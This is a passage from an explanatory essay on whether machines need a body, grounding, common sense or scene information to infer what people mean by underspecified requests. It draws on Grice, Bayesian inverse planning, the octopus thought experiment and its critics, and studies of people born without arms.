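# Does inferring human intent require a body or grounded common sense?

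## What inferring intent involves, and what a body or common sense might add

People leave a lot out when they ask for things. "Pass me a knife" doesn't specify which knife or why the speaker wants it, yet someone standing in the same kitchen usually hands over the right one. To do so, the hearer has to infer the speaker's intent, which is the goal the speaker wants the utterance to achieve. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that its words leave open which object, action or result the speaker wants. Philosophers and linguists study this skill as part of pragmatics, which covers how hearers use context to get from what someone says to what that person means.

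Anyone who builds a machine that takes orders in ordinary language now faces this problem. People give chatbots and household robots the same clipped requests they give each other, and it isn't obvious what a machine would need to fill in the rest. It might need a body, or at least some past experience connecting its words to the things they refer to. Everyday knowledge might be enough, however the machine acquired it. Or the machine might mainly lack information about its immediate surroundings. The evidence comes from a thought experiment about an octopus, the lives of people born without sight or without arms, written tests of language models, and robots fetching things in kitchens.

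### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

A listener can understand a sentence and still miss what the speaker meant by it. For example, someone asked "Could you close the door?" might say "yes" and stay seated. That answers the literal question, which is about the listener's ability, but hardly anyone who asks it wants that answer.

The philosopher Paul Grice built his theory of meaning on this gap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005). For Grice, what a speaker means on a given occasion depends entirely on what the speaker intends, and that intention has layers. In the encyclopedia's example, which involves no words, a driver at night flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognizes her intention. Requests work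 the same way, with an action in place of the belief. A speaker who asks a hearer to close the door wants him to close it, and to do so partly because he recognizes that she wants it closed.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the shared purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. His more specific maxims say that speakers should give enough information but not too much, say only what they have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker might have in mind that would make the remark cooperative after all. Grice called what the speaker conveys this way, without saying it, an implicature.

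In the door example, the reasoning goes roughly like this. She has asked whether he can close the door, but they both know he can, so the literal question is pointless. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. Her question makes sense if she wants the door closed and expects him to work that out, and she has done nothing to discourage that reading. So she is asking him to close it. Nobody goes through these steps consciously, and Grice didn't claim that they do. He required only that an argument of this kind be available to support the intuition. He also noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature. "Could you close the door? No, don't, I'm just wondering if the hinge still sticks" is not contradictory, which is good evidence that the request was never part of the sentence's meaning.

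Grice wrote his maxims as though people talked only to exchange information. He acknowledged that this was too narrow and that the scheme should also cover directing what other people do. His analogies came from physical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect salt. Someone mixing the ingredients doesn't expect an oven cloth, although it may be useful later. The right response depends on the stage of the task as well as on the words.

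Grice also listed what a hearer uses to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to; the cooperative principle and its maxims; the context; other background knowledge; and the assumption that both parties have all of this and know that they do. The list doesn't include a body, but that doesn't settle much, because Grice was describing what the hearer uses and not how the hearer acquired it. A philosopher who thinks nobody can learn what "door" means without having seen or touched one could accept the whole list and still argue that a hearer needs such experience to know the conventional meaning of the words.

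Grice's account has had critics. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, the founders of relevance theory, derive the effects of his maxims from one general principle about relevance. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that linguistic rules govern most of what Grice attributed to inference. The second criticism matters more for machines. If "could you" is a conventional way of making requests in English, a system can learn it like any other piece of English, and reading it correctly shows little about reasoning from context. "Pass me a knife" is a better test because no rule of English determines which knife the speaker wants.

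### Four things "requires a body" can mean

Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in a physical environment. Grounding is a connection between words and the things they are about, made through perception, action or some other causal link. When somebody claims that understanding intent requires embodiment or grounding, the claim could be any of these:

- The hearer must have a body now, at the moment of interpreting the request.
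- The hearer must have learned through senses and action at some point, whatever equipment it has today. A person who goes blind at forty still has forty years of seeing behind her. A text-only language model, trained on writing with no images, sound or robot data, has nothing of the kind. The symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols could get meaning from nothing but other symbols, is a worry about this sort of learning.
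- The hearer must have common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that speakers take for granted: that bread knives have teeth, say, or that nobody slices sliced bread.
- The hearer must have situational access, meaning information about the present scene. It has to know that there is a loaf on the counter and what state the loaf is in.

A body, common sense and situational access don't always occur together. A friend on the telephone has a body, plenty of common sense and a lifetime of handling bread, but can't tell which knife the caller wants until the caller mentions the loaf. A robot with a good camera can see the loaf but may not know what bread is for. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes household episodes in which the text states every object and its relevant properties, so even a system without sensors has full situational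 access and only has to work out what the person wants.

The word "grounding" adds confusion because people apply it to two of the four. Sometimes it refers to how a system learned its words, and sometimes to linking the phrase "the red key" to a particular key in view. The second is a matter of situational access, which a written list of keys and their positions can also support.

Something is required, or necessary, for inferring intent if no person or machine can do it without that thing, so one clear case of success without it refutes the claim. It is sufficient if having it is enough, so one case of failure despite having it refutes that claim. An argument for bodies may show only that they help. A body could be an easy and reliable way to learn about bread, or about what is on the counter, even if books and descriptions can provide the same information.

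Failures are harder to interpret than successes because they can have several causes. A text-only model that misinterprets a request lacks a body and any experience of seeing and handling things, but it may also lack an adequate description of the room. The failure alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Researchers can get better evidence from a paired test, in which they ask the same question with and without one decisive fact and check whether the answer changes.

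### Working backward to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned a close relative of Grice's reasoning into mathematics. Planning runs from a goal to actions: somebody who wants toast works out how to get it. Inverse planning runs the other way, and infers the goal by asking which goal would best explain what the person did. It rests on a principle of rationality, the expectation that people will choose efficient ways of getting what they want, given what they believe. Their formula covers actions only:

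P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The vertical bar means "given" and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has acted. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if the person had that goal. An observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

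To get the likelihoods, Baker and colleagues gave every move a cost and assumed that people usually take the lower-cost option. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × expected cost), where β sets how consistently the person favors lower-cost actions. An observer can learn a lot from a detour when β is high, because detours are then very rare, but little when β is low and people wander about.

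In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The experimenters had told them that the dots were intelligent aliens that could pass through gaps in walls but not through walls. In two of the animations, the dot took the same path around a wall, but only one of the walls had a gap in it. When there was a gap, viewers gave a significantly lower probability early on to the goal for which it was a shortcut. An alien heading for that goal would have gone through the gap. This is a small paired test, and the viewers knew what an alien could do from the instructions rather than from experience.

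People who want help also talk. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, added the words. In simplified notation:

P(goal | words, actions, situation) ∝ P(words | goal, situation) × P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The new formula contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Bayes' rule on its own gives one likelihood for the words and actions together. Splitting it into two separate factors is legitimate only if the two are independent once the goal and the situation are fixed, so that hearing what the person said tells the observer nothing further about what the person did. (Ying and colleagues assume independence given the plan, but in their model each goal has exactly one plan, so it comes to the same thing.)

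Real speakers often violate this. A cook who has just put a loaf on the board says "a knife" instead of "the bread knife" because the hearer saw the loaf go down. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) captures part of this by letting what people say depend on the current state of the scene, which their earlier actions have changed. In one of its examples, a person puts three plates on a table and then says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include the number of forks, but the listener can infer it from the plates.

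The version of the model that uses words matches human judgment well, at least in a small world. Ying and colleagues showed 120 people short scenes in which a human and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four colored gems from behind locked doors. Half of the participants also read the human's instruction to the robot. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96, and instructions made the inferences quicker and less uncertain. The model had no body or camera and received each maze as a symbolic description. So a model can infer goals much as people do without a body when there are only four possible goals, far fewer than in a kitchen, and someone has written out all the rules.

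### The bread knife and the butter knife

Suppose somebody unwraps a loaf of bread and says "pass me a knife". The drawer contains a bread knife and a butter knife, and before the unwrapping, each has a 0.5 probability of being the one they want. The words fit both equally well, so their factor cancels out and only the action matters. Say that a person who means to slice bread would unwrap the loaf at this point with probability 0.6, and a person who means to spread butter would do so with probability 0.2. If the loaf is already sliced, the probability for slicing drops to 0.05, because somebody who wanted to slice bread would hardly bother with this loaf, and the probability for spreading rises to 0.6. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula.

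| Loaf | Knife wanted | Prior | Probability of unwrapping | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Bread knife | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Whole | Butter knife | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sliced | Bread knife | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Sliced | Butter knife | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The request and the gesture are identical in both cases, and the right answer flips. (Keeping the prior at 0.5 is a simplification. A sliced loaf on the counter would probably lower the odds of slicing before anyone touched it.)

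To choose the right knife, the hearer needed to know that the loaf was sliced, which is situational access, and what a sliced loaf implies about the person's plans, which is common sense. The first fact could come from a camera or from the sentence "the loaf is already sliced", and the calculation would be the same. A hearer who sees the slices but draws no conclusion from them still gives the bread knife a probability of 0.75 and hands over the wrong knife. A hearer with perfect common sense who can't find out about the loaf, and who thinks it equally likely to be whole or sliced, gives the bread knife about 0.45, which is close to a coin toss. Looking at the loaf or asking about it would fix this, but better reasoning would not.

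What a person says can also shift the inference back toward the bread knife. Suppose the loaf is sliced but the person says "pass me the big knife", which people say with probability 0.4 when they want a bread knife and 0.02 when they want a butter knife. The probability that the person wants the bread knife, perhaps for a second loaf, then rises from 0.08 to about 0.63.

Nothing in the calculation refers to the hearer's body. But like Grice's list, it doesn't explain how a hearer learns, because the formula takes the 0.6 and the 0.05 as given. A hearer might need to have handled bread to estimate these figures accurately, or reading a lot about breakfast might work just as well.

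A system can have all the relevant information and still fail to combine it properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their inverse-planning program with GPT-4V, an early language model also trained on images. Even with all the relevant information, GPT-4V did significantly worse at both identifying the goal and helping. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that situational access is not sufficient. Careless use of evidence can also mislead a system designed to infer goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that treats its own behavior as evidence may notice that it has been standing still and conclude that the person must have a goal that requires no help.

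### Common sense by hand

In a maze, distances supply the likelihoods, but a kitchen requires everyday knowledge, which early AI researchers expected to write in themselves. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1963; first presented in 1958) proposed putting everyday statements into a formal language, so that a program could draw conclusions from them and act when a conclusion took the form of a command. The best-known program with hand-written knowledge of its subject was SHRDLU. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU and the belief behind it, that a computer can't deal sensibly with language unless it understands the subject under discussion. The paper illustrates this with two sentences in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they"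 advocated revolution. Grammar isn't enough to tell who "they" are without some knowledge of councilmen. SHRDLU's own subject was a simulated tabletop of toy blocks and a robot with one hand and one eye. Within that world it handled several of the problems described above. It replied that it didn't know which pyramid the user meant when there was more than one, and it treated a question beginning "will you please" as a command. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", which can be parsed in two ways, it chose the reading that made sense in the current scene. So by 1971 a program with no physical body was resolving underspecified instructions, but it had full access to its situation and all the common sense its tiny world required. It had no entry for the word "steeple" until the user typed in a definition, and a person would have had to supply the facts for every new subject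 in the same way.

Bayesian inverse planning systems also need someone to specify by hand a list of goals and a model of how actions change the world, which limits their use with open-ended requests, as Hosseynzadeh and colleagues note. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and their colleagues use a language model in their programs to estimate how likely a person would be to say a particular sentence given a particular plan, but the researchers still wrote the list of goals themselves.

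Knowing what someone wants is also different from acting on it. A person with no sense of smell can understand "see if this milk is off" without being able to do what was asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program handles the two separately, first working out how probable each goal is and then picking the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

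## The octopus thought experiment: can text alone teach what speakers mean?

People had to write down everything SHRDLU knew, whereas language models learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. By 2020 they scored well enough on reading tests that some researchers had begun to say they understood language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU means natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected that a system trained only on the form of language has no way of learning its meaning, however much text it gets.

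### The octopus on the cable

By form, Bender and Koller meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to convey. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent that the expression can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent from it. As in Grice's account, the conventional meaning of the words is only the hearer's starting point. So on this definition, a system that can't infer intent doesn't understand language.

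In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see either island and knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A itself, posing as B.

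Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk, where a reply only has to fit what came before. It struggles when A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the parts. A might accept the reply "Cool idea, great job!", which the octopus could give because B used to say it, but only because A would read a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help here, because the task requires connecting words to real things, along with reasoning and some inventiveness.

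### The premise about evidence

The argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to communicative intents, which are about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can work out how expressions relate to intents from expressions alone.
4. So a system trained on such data can't learn meaning.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 describes the data, so the conclusion depends mainly on step 3. Step 3 is the claim that text alone doesn't reveal enough for a reader to work out what the writers were trying to do. That isn't obvious, since people often infer causes they can't observe from effects they can. Bender and Koller supported the claim largely with the octopus, so their argument depends heavily on whether the story is a fair test of it.

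*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper about how researchers report the failures of language systems, finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning is contact with a nonlinguistic reality, a system whose only contact with the world is through language can't have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. The paper also criticizes researchers who cite the argument and then offer a new training technique as the remedy. The improved model still learns from form alone, so the argument, if sound, applies to it too.

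### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The octopus thought experiment descends from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself following a program's rules for answering Chinese messages by matching the shapes of the symbols. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word, and he concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. Searle granted that the machine could behave perfectly, but Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so their argument is partly a prediction.

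In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not only to the people who read its output. He imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. This would be very hard for an adult learning a second language, though codebreakers do something similar by relying on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition leads only to more unexplained symbols. His solution was to tie basic words to the senses. A system would learn from experience which visible features distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the word "horse" to those features. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

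Harnad aimed this at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and hoped that neural networks would supply the link to the senses. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but text-only ones have no senses to link to, and Harnad now applies his argument to them. In *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, he describes earlier work with colleagues, which found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A learner can therefore learn many words from definitions, but must already know what some starting set of words refers to. Harnad thinks this knowledge must ultimately come from seeing and handling things. In his example, a castaway has only mushrooms to eat, some of them poisonous. A companion's description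 of the poisonous ones helps only if the castaway already knows what the words in it refer to. A language model has no such starting set, so in his view it lacks indirect, verbal grounding as well as direct grounding. He allows that it can still provide indirect grounding to human readers, as a dictionary can.

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion by considering what a learner can access. They described five widening scopes: a small collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, embodied action and social interaction. They argued that learners can pick up things about language from each wider scope that they can't get from the narrower ones, so nobody could learn a language just by listening to the radio, just by watching television, or without other people. They accepted that the body could be virtual, in a simulated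 world. One of Bisk's coauthors, Jacob Andreas, later wrote the most direct reply to step 3.

### What text reveals about its authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that people write for reasons. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to suit. A model sees only the words, but it can predict them better if it works out what kind of person is writing. If a text says that the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is, the next few words depend on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would think. Probability theory expresses the point like this:

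P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | author, text so far) × P(author | text so far)

The sum runs over possible writers, each with their own beliefs and goals. The last factor is inverse planning again, with writing as the action. Nobody has to tell a model to make this inference, because training rewards the inference whenever it improves the model's predictions.

To test the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article contained ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, then checked whether its internal state halfway through an article revealed the author's type. It did 98% of the time, which is probably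 close to the best possible score. If the sets are the same size and don't overlap, an author who believes both will draw the first five statements all from one set about one time in 16, and will then look exactly like someone who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe both sets, even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Larger models trained on real text do something similar. Andreas describes how Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers set that unit's value by hand, the network wrote reviews with the matching attitude. In another study he covers, researchers changed a model's internal record of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour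 that beaker out.

These results refute step 3 if it means that text reveals nothing about intent, but they don't show how much text reveals. Andreas describes them as narrow slices of belief and intention, and suggests that training might go better with more information about the setting in which people wrote. Reviews are an easy case, since reviewers set out to express their attitudes. Someone who says "pass me a knife" doesn't explain why, so a model has to learn about the goal from other texts that state it.

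### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference, the link from a word to a thing. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although there is nothing to point at. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of glass. Something is a stamp because of its role, which is to be bought and attached to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, meaning lies mostly in how concepts relate to each other. Text contains a lot of evidence about those relations because human concepts produced it, just as the moon's motion contains evidence about gravity.

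Abstract words weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to, because it already allowed for intents about things outside language that aren't physical, such as bank accounts and imaginary worlds. The better evidence against it is that relations learned from text resemble relations learned through perception. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a text-trained model recovered the main geometry of color space, roughly which colors are close to which, and another in which a few examples were enough to match a model's words to what they refer to.

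That bears on a second thought experiment in Bender and Koller's paper. A system trains on text and, separately, on many photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought the test unfair to such a system. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) found the internal representations of language models and computer vision models similar enough to relate to one another, and calls this thought experiment misleading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that word representations from text map onto visual ones accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive to people who think that only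 causal contact with things can make a representation be about them. Matching structure might also do this, so an octopus with photographs might learn more than Bender and Koller supposed, although someone would probably have to tell it what a few of them showed. Without photographs, as Piantadosi and Hill concede, it doesn't know what a coconut looks like.

In *Pragmatic norms are all you need*, Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. He traces the problem to the theory that thinking is computation over inner symbols, which must each be connected to something in the world. Language models don't have to work that way, and he thinks the theories of meaning that would make the problem apply to them anyway are mistaken. If meaning is only a matter of using words according to a community's norms, a model that does so needs no further grounding.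 This would remove an objection in principle, but it leaves open whether a particular model follows those norms, including the one that makes "could you close the door?" a request to close it.

### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks the more basic question of whether a mind needs senses at all. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything, and argues that it could still do arithmetic, think about itself and form hypotheses about what else exists. He considers theories that might rule out such a being, including the theory that all thought involves the body, and finds that the evidence supports only weaker versions, such as the claim that some thought involves the body.

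His "thinker/talker", which reads and writes but has no other senses, is a closer parallel to a language model. He thinks it could have thoughts about Barack Obama, because its use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Obama. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in a review of this debate, notes that people refer to the Andromeda galaxy in the same way, without having visited it. By this reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, since it got the word from two people who eat them. Harnad would call such meaning parasitic on the people who have the real experience. The two views differ on whether to credit the meaning to the octopus or to those people, but neither predicts what the octopus will type.

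Chalmers accepts that a being that thinks and talks but has no senses couldn't fully grasp "red", concepts of bodily action, or perhaps space. In his debate slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he says that some kinds of understanding need sensory grounding, but that good enough performance on cognitive tasks doesn't. His argument is only about what is possible, though. He thinks a human born with no senses would probably never learn to think, and he doesn't claim that predicting words actually produces a thinker.

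### Grounding without a body, and world models

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) distinguish grounding, which gives symbols consistent values based on something outside the symbols, from embodiment, which is presence in the physical world. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction need grounding, but none needs a body. A program that works on the internet can take actions, see what happens and learn from it. By this standard, the octopus is worst off while it only eavesdrops, because once it starts answering A, it can try things and see how she responds.

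They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how they define intelligence. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, even if one isn't necessary in principle. They argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, but a robot handling a household request, such as finding the right knife, may still need it.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li disagree with the optimists about text on this point. Each has founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence and World Labs respectively, to build world models, internal models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that language models' "common-sense is skin deep", and both men argued that grounding is necessary at the 2023 debate hosted by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, with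 Chalmers on the other side. Li's essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) argued that even models trained on images were poor at judging distance, orientation and size. Neither LeCun nor Li insists on a humanlike body, since models can learn much of what they need from video and simulated spaces.

The best argument for their position is that people leave a lot out of writing. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to the text that trains a large language model, which would take a person well over 100,000 years to read. Much of what the child sees is too ordinary for anyone to write down, such as how a full cup tips. The byte count overstates the difference between sight and text, because what the child sees changes little from one moment to the next.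 Ma and Narayanan answer that low bandwidth is a practical limit and not a theoretical one, but practical limits are what matter to someone building a robot.

This position predicts that a text-only system will follow instructions well when people have described the consequences of an action, and badly when the right response depends on physical details that nobody mentions. A system with a good world model should cope better in unfamiliar scenes. Chalmers reports that a version of GPT-4 with image input did about as well on standardized exams as the text version, but written exams hardly test this prediction. Testing robot policies that forecast future images is a better approach, and researchers have begun to do this.

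Even a perfect world model wouldn't be enough to infer intent. In the inverse-planning formula, it would help estimate the likelihood, because predicting what someone would do to reach a goal requires knowing what their actions would achieve. But it wouldn't provide information about which goals people tend to have. A simulation of the kitchen can predict equally well what will happen if the robot passes the bread knife or the butter knife, but those predictions don't show which knife the person wants.

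### What the octopus lacks

The octopus has a capable body, but it has never encountered coconuts, ropes or bears, either directly or in any thorough description. B has encountered such things or at least heard plenty about them. B is on another island, though, and can't see the bear either. When A's message arrives, both B and the octopus have only that message to tell them about her present situation, so being able to observe the situation can't explain why B would do better.

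The octopus's failure has two possible explanations, and the story doesn't distinguish between them. B learned English through the senses and also knows a great deal about the world, while the octopus has neither advantage. Bender and Koller blame the missing link between words and things, but an eavesdropper who had heard only two castaways' daily chat would know little about the world whatever its senses were like. A second version of the test would give the same octopus a library, including wilderness guides and survivors' accounts of bear attacks, but no new sensory access, which would put it much closer to a language model's position.

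To help A, the octopus would need to have read that bears can outrun people, that running may encourage a chase, and that standing one's ground, looking large and making noise often works better than fighting. It would also help to know how far away the bear is, what kind it is, and whether A has a hut or a boat nearby, which B would have to ask about too. The octopus would also have to infer that A is asking for a weapon because she wants to survive, so the most helpful reply may be to tell her to forget the weapon and hold the sticks over her head. Working that out takes common sense about people and bears, and books contain plenty of it.

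The octopus doesn't need to recognize a stick to do any of this, because A is holding the sticks and can connect the word to them herself. In the catapult episode, Bender and Koller treat A's contribution as a sign that the octopus's reply was empty. But in the bear episode, a reply that relies on A in the same way could save her life, as long as the words are right. Harnad allows that a dictionary can help a human reader in this way. If A asked the octopus to fetch the sticks, however, it would need some way to sense things and tell which of them are sticks.

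### How the forecast turned out

Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and its continuations gave no useful advice. Chatbots trained on text have given sensible answers to such messages since about 2022, so the forecast was wrong about practical advice. Models of that period could also track who believed what. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 predicted that a physicist would expect a bowling ball and a leaf to fall equally fast in a vacuum, and that someone new to the demonstration would expect the ball to land first.

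Ma and Narayanan also point to a Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in which people chat with a human and a machine and guess which is which. People judged Llama 3.1, a text-only model playing a persona, to be the human 56% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because the chats lasted five minutes and Bender and Koller had granted that the octopus could handle small talk.

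Their defenders have a better reply available about the chatbots. Companies don't train these on raw text alone. People also rate the answers, and the ratings carry information about what users wanted. Bender and Koller accepted that form plus extra data of this sort could teach meaning, to the extent that the data reflect speakers' intents, and Ma and Narayanan use such ratings as an example of how a model can learn to tell good outcomes from bad. So perhaps chatbots succeeded because they were no longer in the octopus's position. But if so, what they needed was human feedback on written answers, which is a long way from a body. (Many newer models also train on images, so their successes say little about text alone.)

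The claim that the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects still stands, at least for an octopus that has never had a description or a picture of one. Tests can't settle other parts of the argument. Whether a model that answers correctly still lacks meaning depends on how meaning is defined, and a defender can always say that a test the model passes isn't sensitive enough. Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding, and thinks that at some point, whether a model "really" understands becomes a question about words. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Ellie Pavlick, who argued on Chalmers's side in the 2023 debate, would rather examine models' internal representations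 to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

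## People born without sight, without arms, or without early access to language

Some people grow up without one of the usual sources of information about human life, although nobody has grown up with only overheard messages, like the octopus. Some are born blind, a few are born without arms, and many deaf children spend years surrounded by a language they can't hear. Researchers treat these lives as natural experiments on how well people understand each other without a certain kind of experience, since it would be unethical to deprive anyone of it deliberately.

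Most of these studies test whether people can recognize an action, read a face or work out what somebody believes, and hardly any involve requests like "pass me a knife". A hearer may need any of these abilities to infer intent, but none of them is the same as inferring intent. This difference matters most for the studies of deaf people.

### Recognizing actions without being able to perform them

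According to motor simulation theory, people understand an action by imitating it internally. The watcher's brain converts the movements it sees into the commands for making them, and the watcher recognizes the action because he knows what he does when he moves that way. The theory became popular after Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues discovered mirror neurons, cells in macaque brains that are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform a similar one. Rizzolatti and two colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015), that people understand an action when seeing it "causes the motor system of the observer to 'resonate'".

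Recognizing an action isn't enough to know why someone is doing it, but it is often the first step. If someone is unwrapping a loaf, a hearer has to recognize that action before using it as a clue to why the person is doing it.

People born without arms are a good test of the theory because they have never made the movements in question, and the brain areas that would normally control the arms serve neighboring parts of the body instead. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) compared five such people with people who had typical limbs. Participants watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, until they could name the action. The five needed no more of the clip than the other participants. They could also use fine details of a movement to judge an actor's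 state of mind or predict how the action would turn out, which is closer to inferring intent.

In a harder task, participants watched animations that showed an actor only as a dozen points of light on the head and main joints. Three of the five did worse than expected with arm actions, and two did slightly better. At the time, the researchers took those two successes as evidence that vision alone can interpret even very poor images.

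Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) changed their minds after testing three more people. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reported on eight people with missing upper limbs and 27 controls. On the ordinary mimes, the eight again did as well as the controls, and the data were about six times more likely if the eight were at least as good as the controls than if they were worse. But with the points of light, the seven who had legs typically recognized only 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. On the 20 other actions, they typically recognized 18, compared with 17 for the controls. The eighth, who had no legs either, did worse than the controls on both kinds. Nearly everybody recognized all 20 arm actions when an actor mimed them in normal video, so the actions themselves were familiar.

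Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people usually recognize actions by sight, matching what they see to a stored description, and fall back on covert imitation when the match fails. They compare this imitation to lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but isn't necessary for understanding it. On this account, having arms may help someone identify a half-hidden movement in poor light, but makes little difference in good light.

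The participants' bodies varied more than the phrase "born without upper limbs" suggests. Only three of the eight had no trace of either arm, and one had normally working hands attached just below the shoulders and could presumably imitate quite a few hand movements. A defender of motor simulation might also point out that people without arms do many things with their feet, and that the brain areas that control their feet become active when they watch someone else's hands. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that this activity must come after recognition, because a viewer can't translate guitar playing into foot movements before recognizing it as guitar playing. Pomiechowska and Csibra describe a similar alternative for mirroring in general, in which the motor system responds because the observer has already interpreted the action.

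Patients with damage to the motor system often have trouble recognizing actions, which seems to support the theory. But their injuries usually extend to other areas, and some patients can still recognize actions. One man's motor regions wasted away over three years, and he still recognized actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

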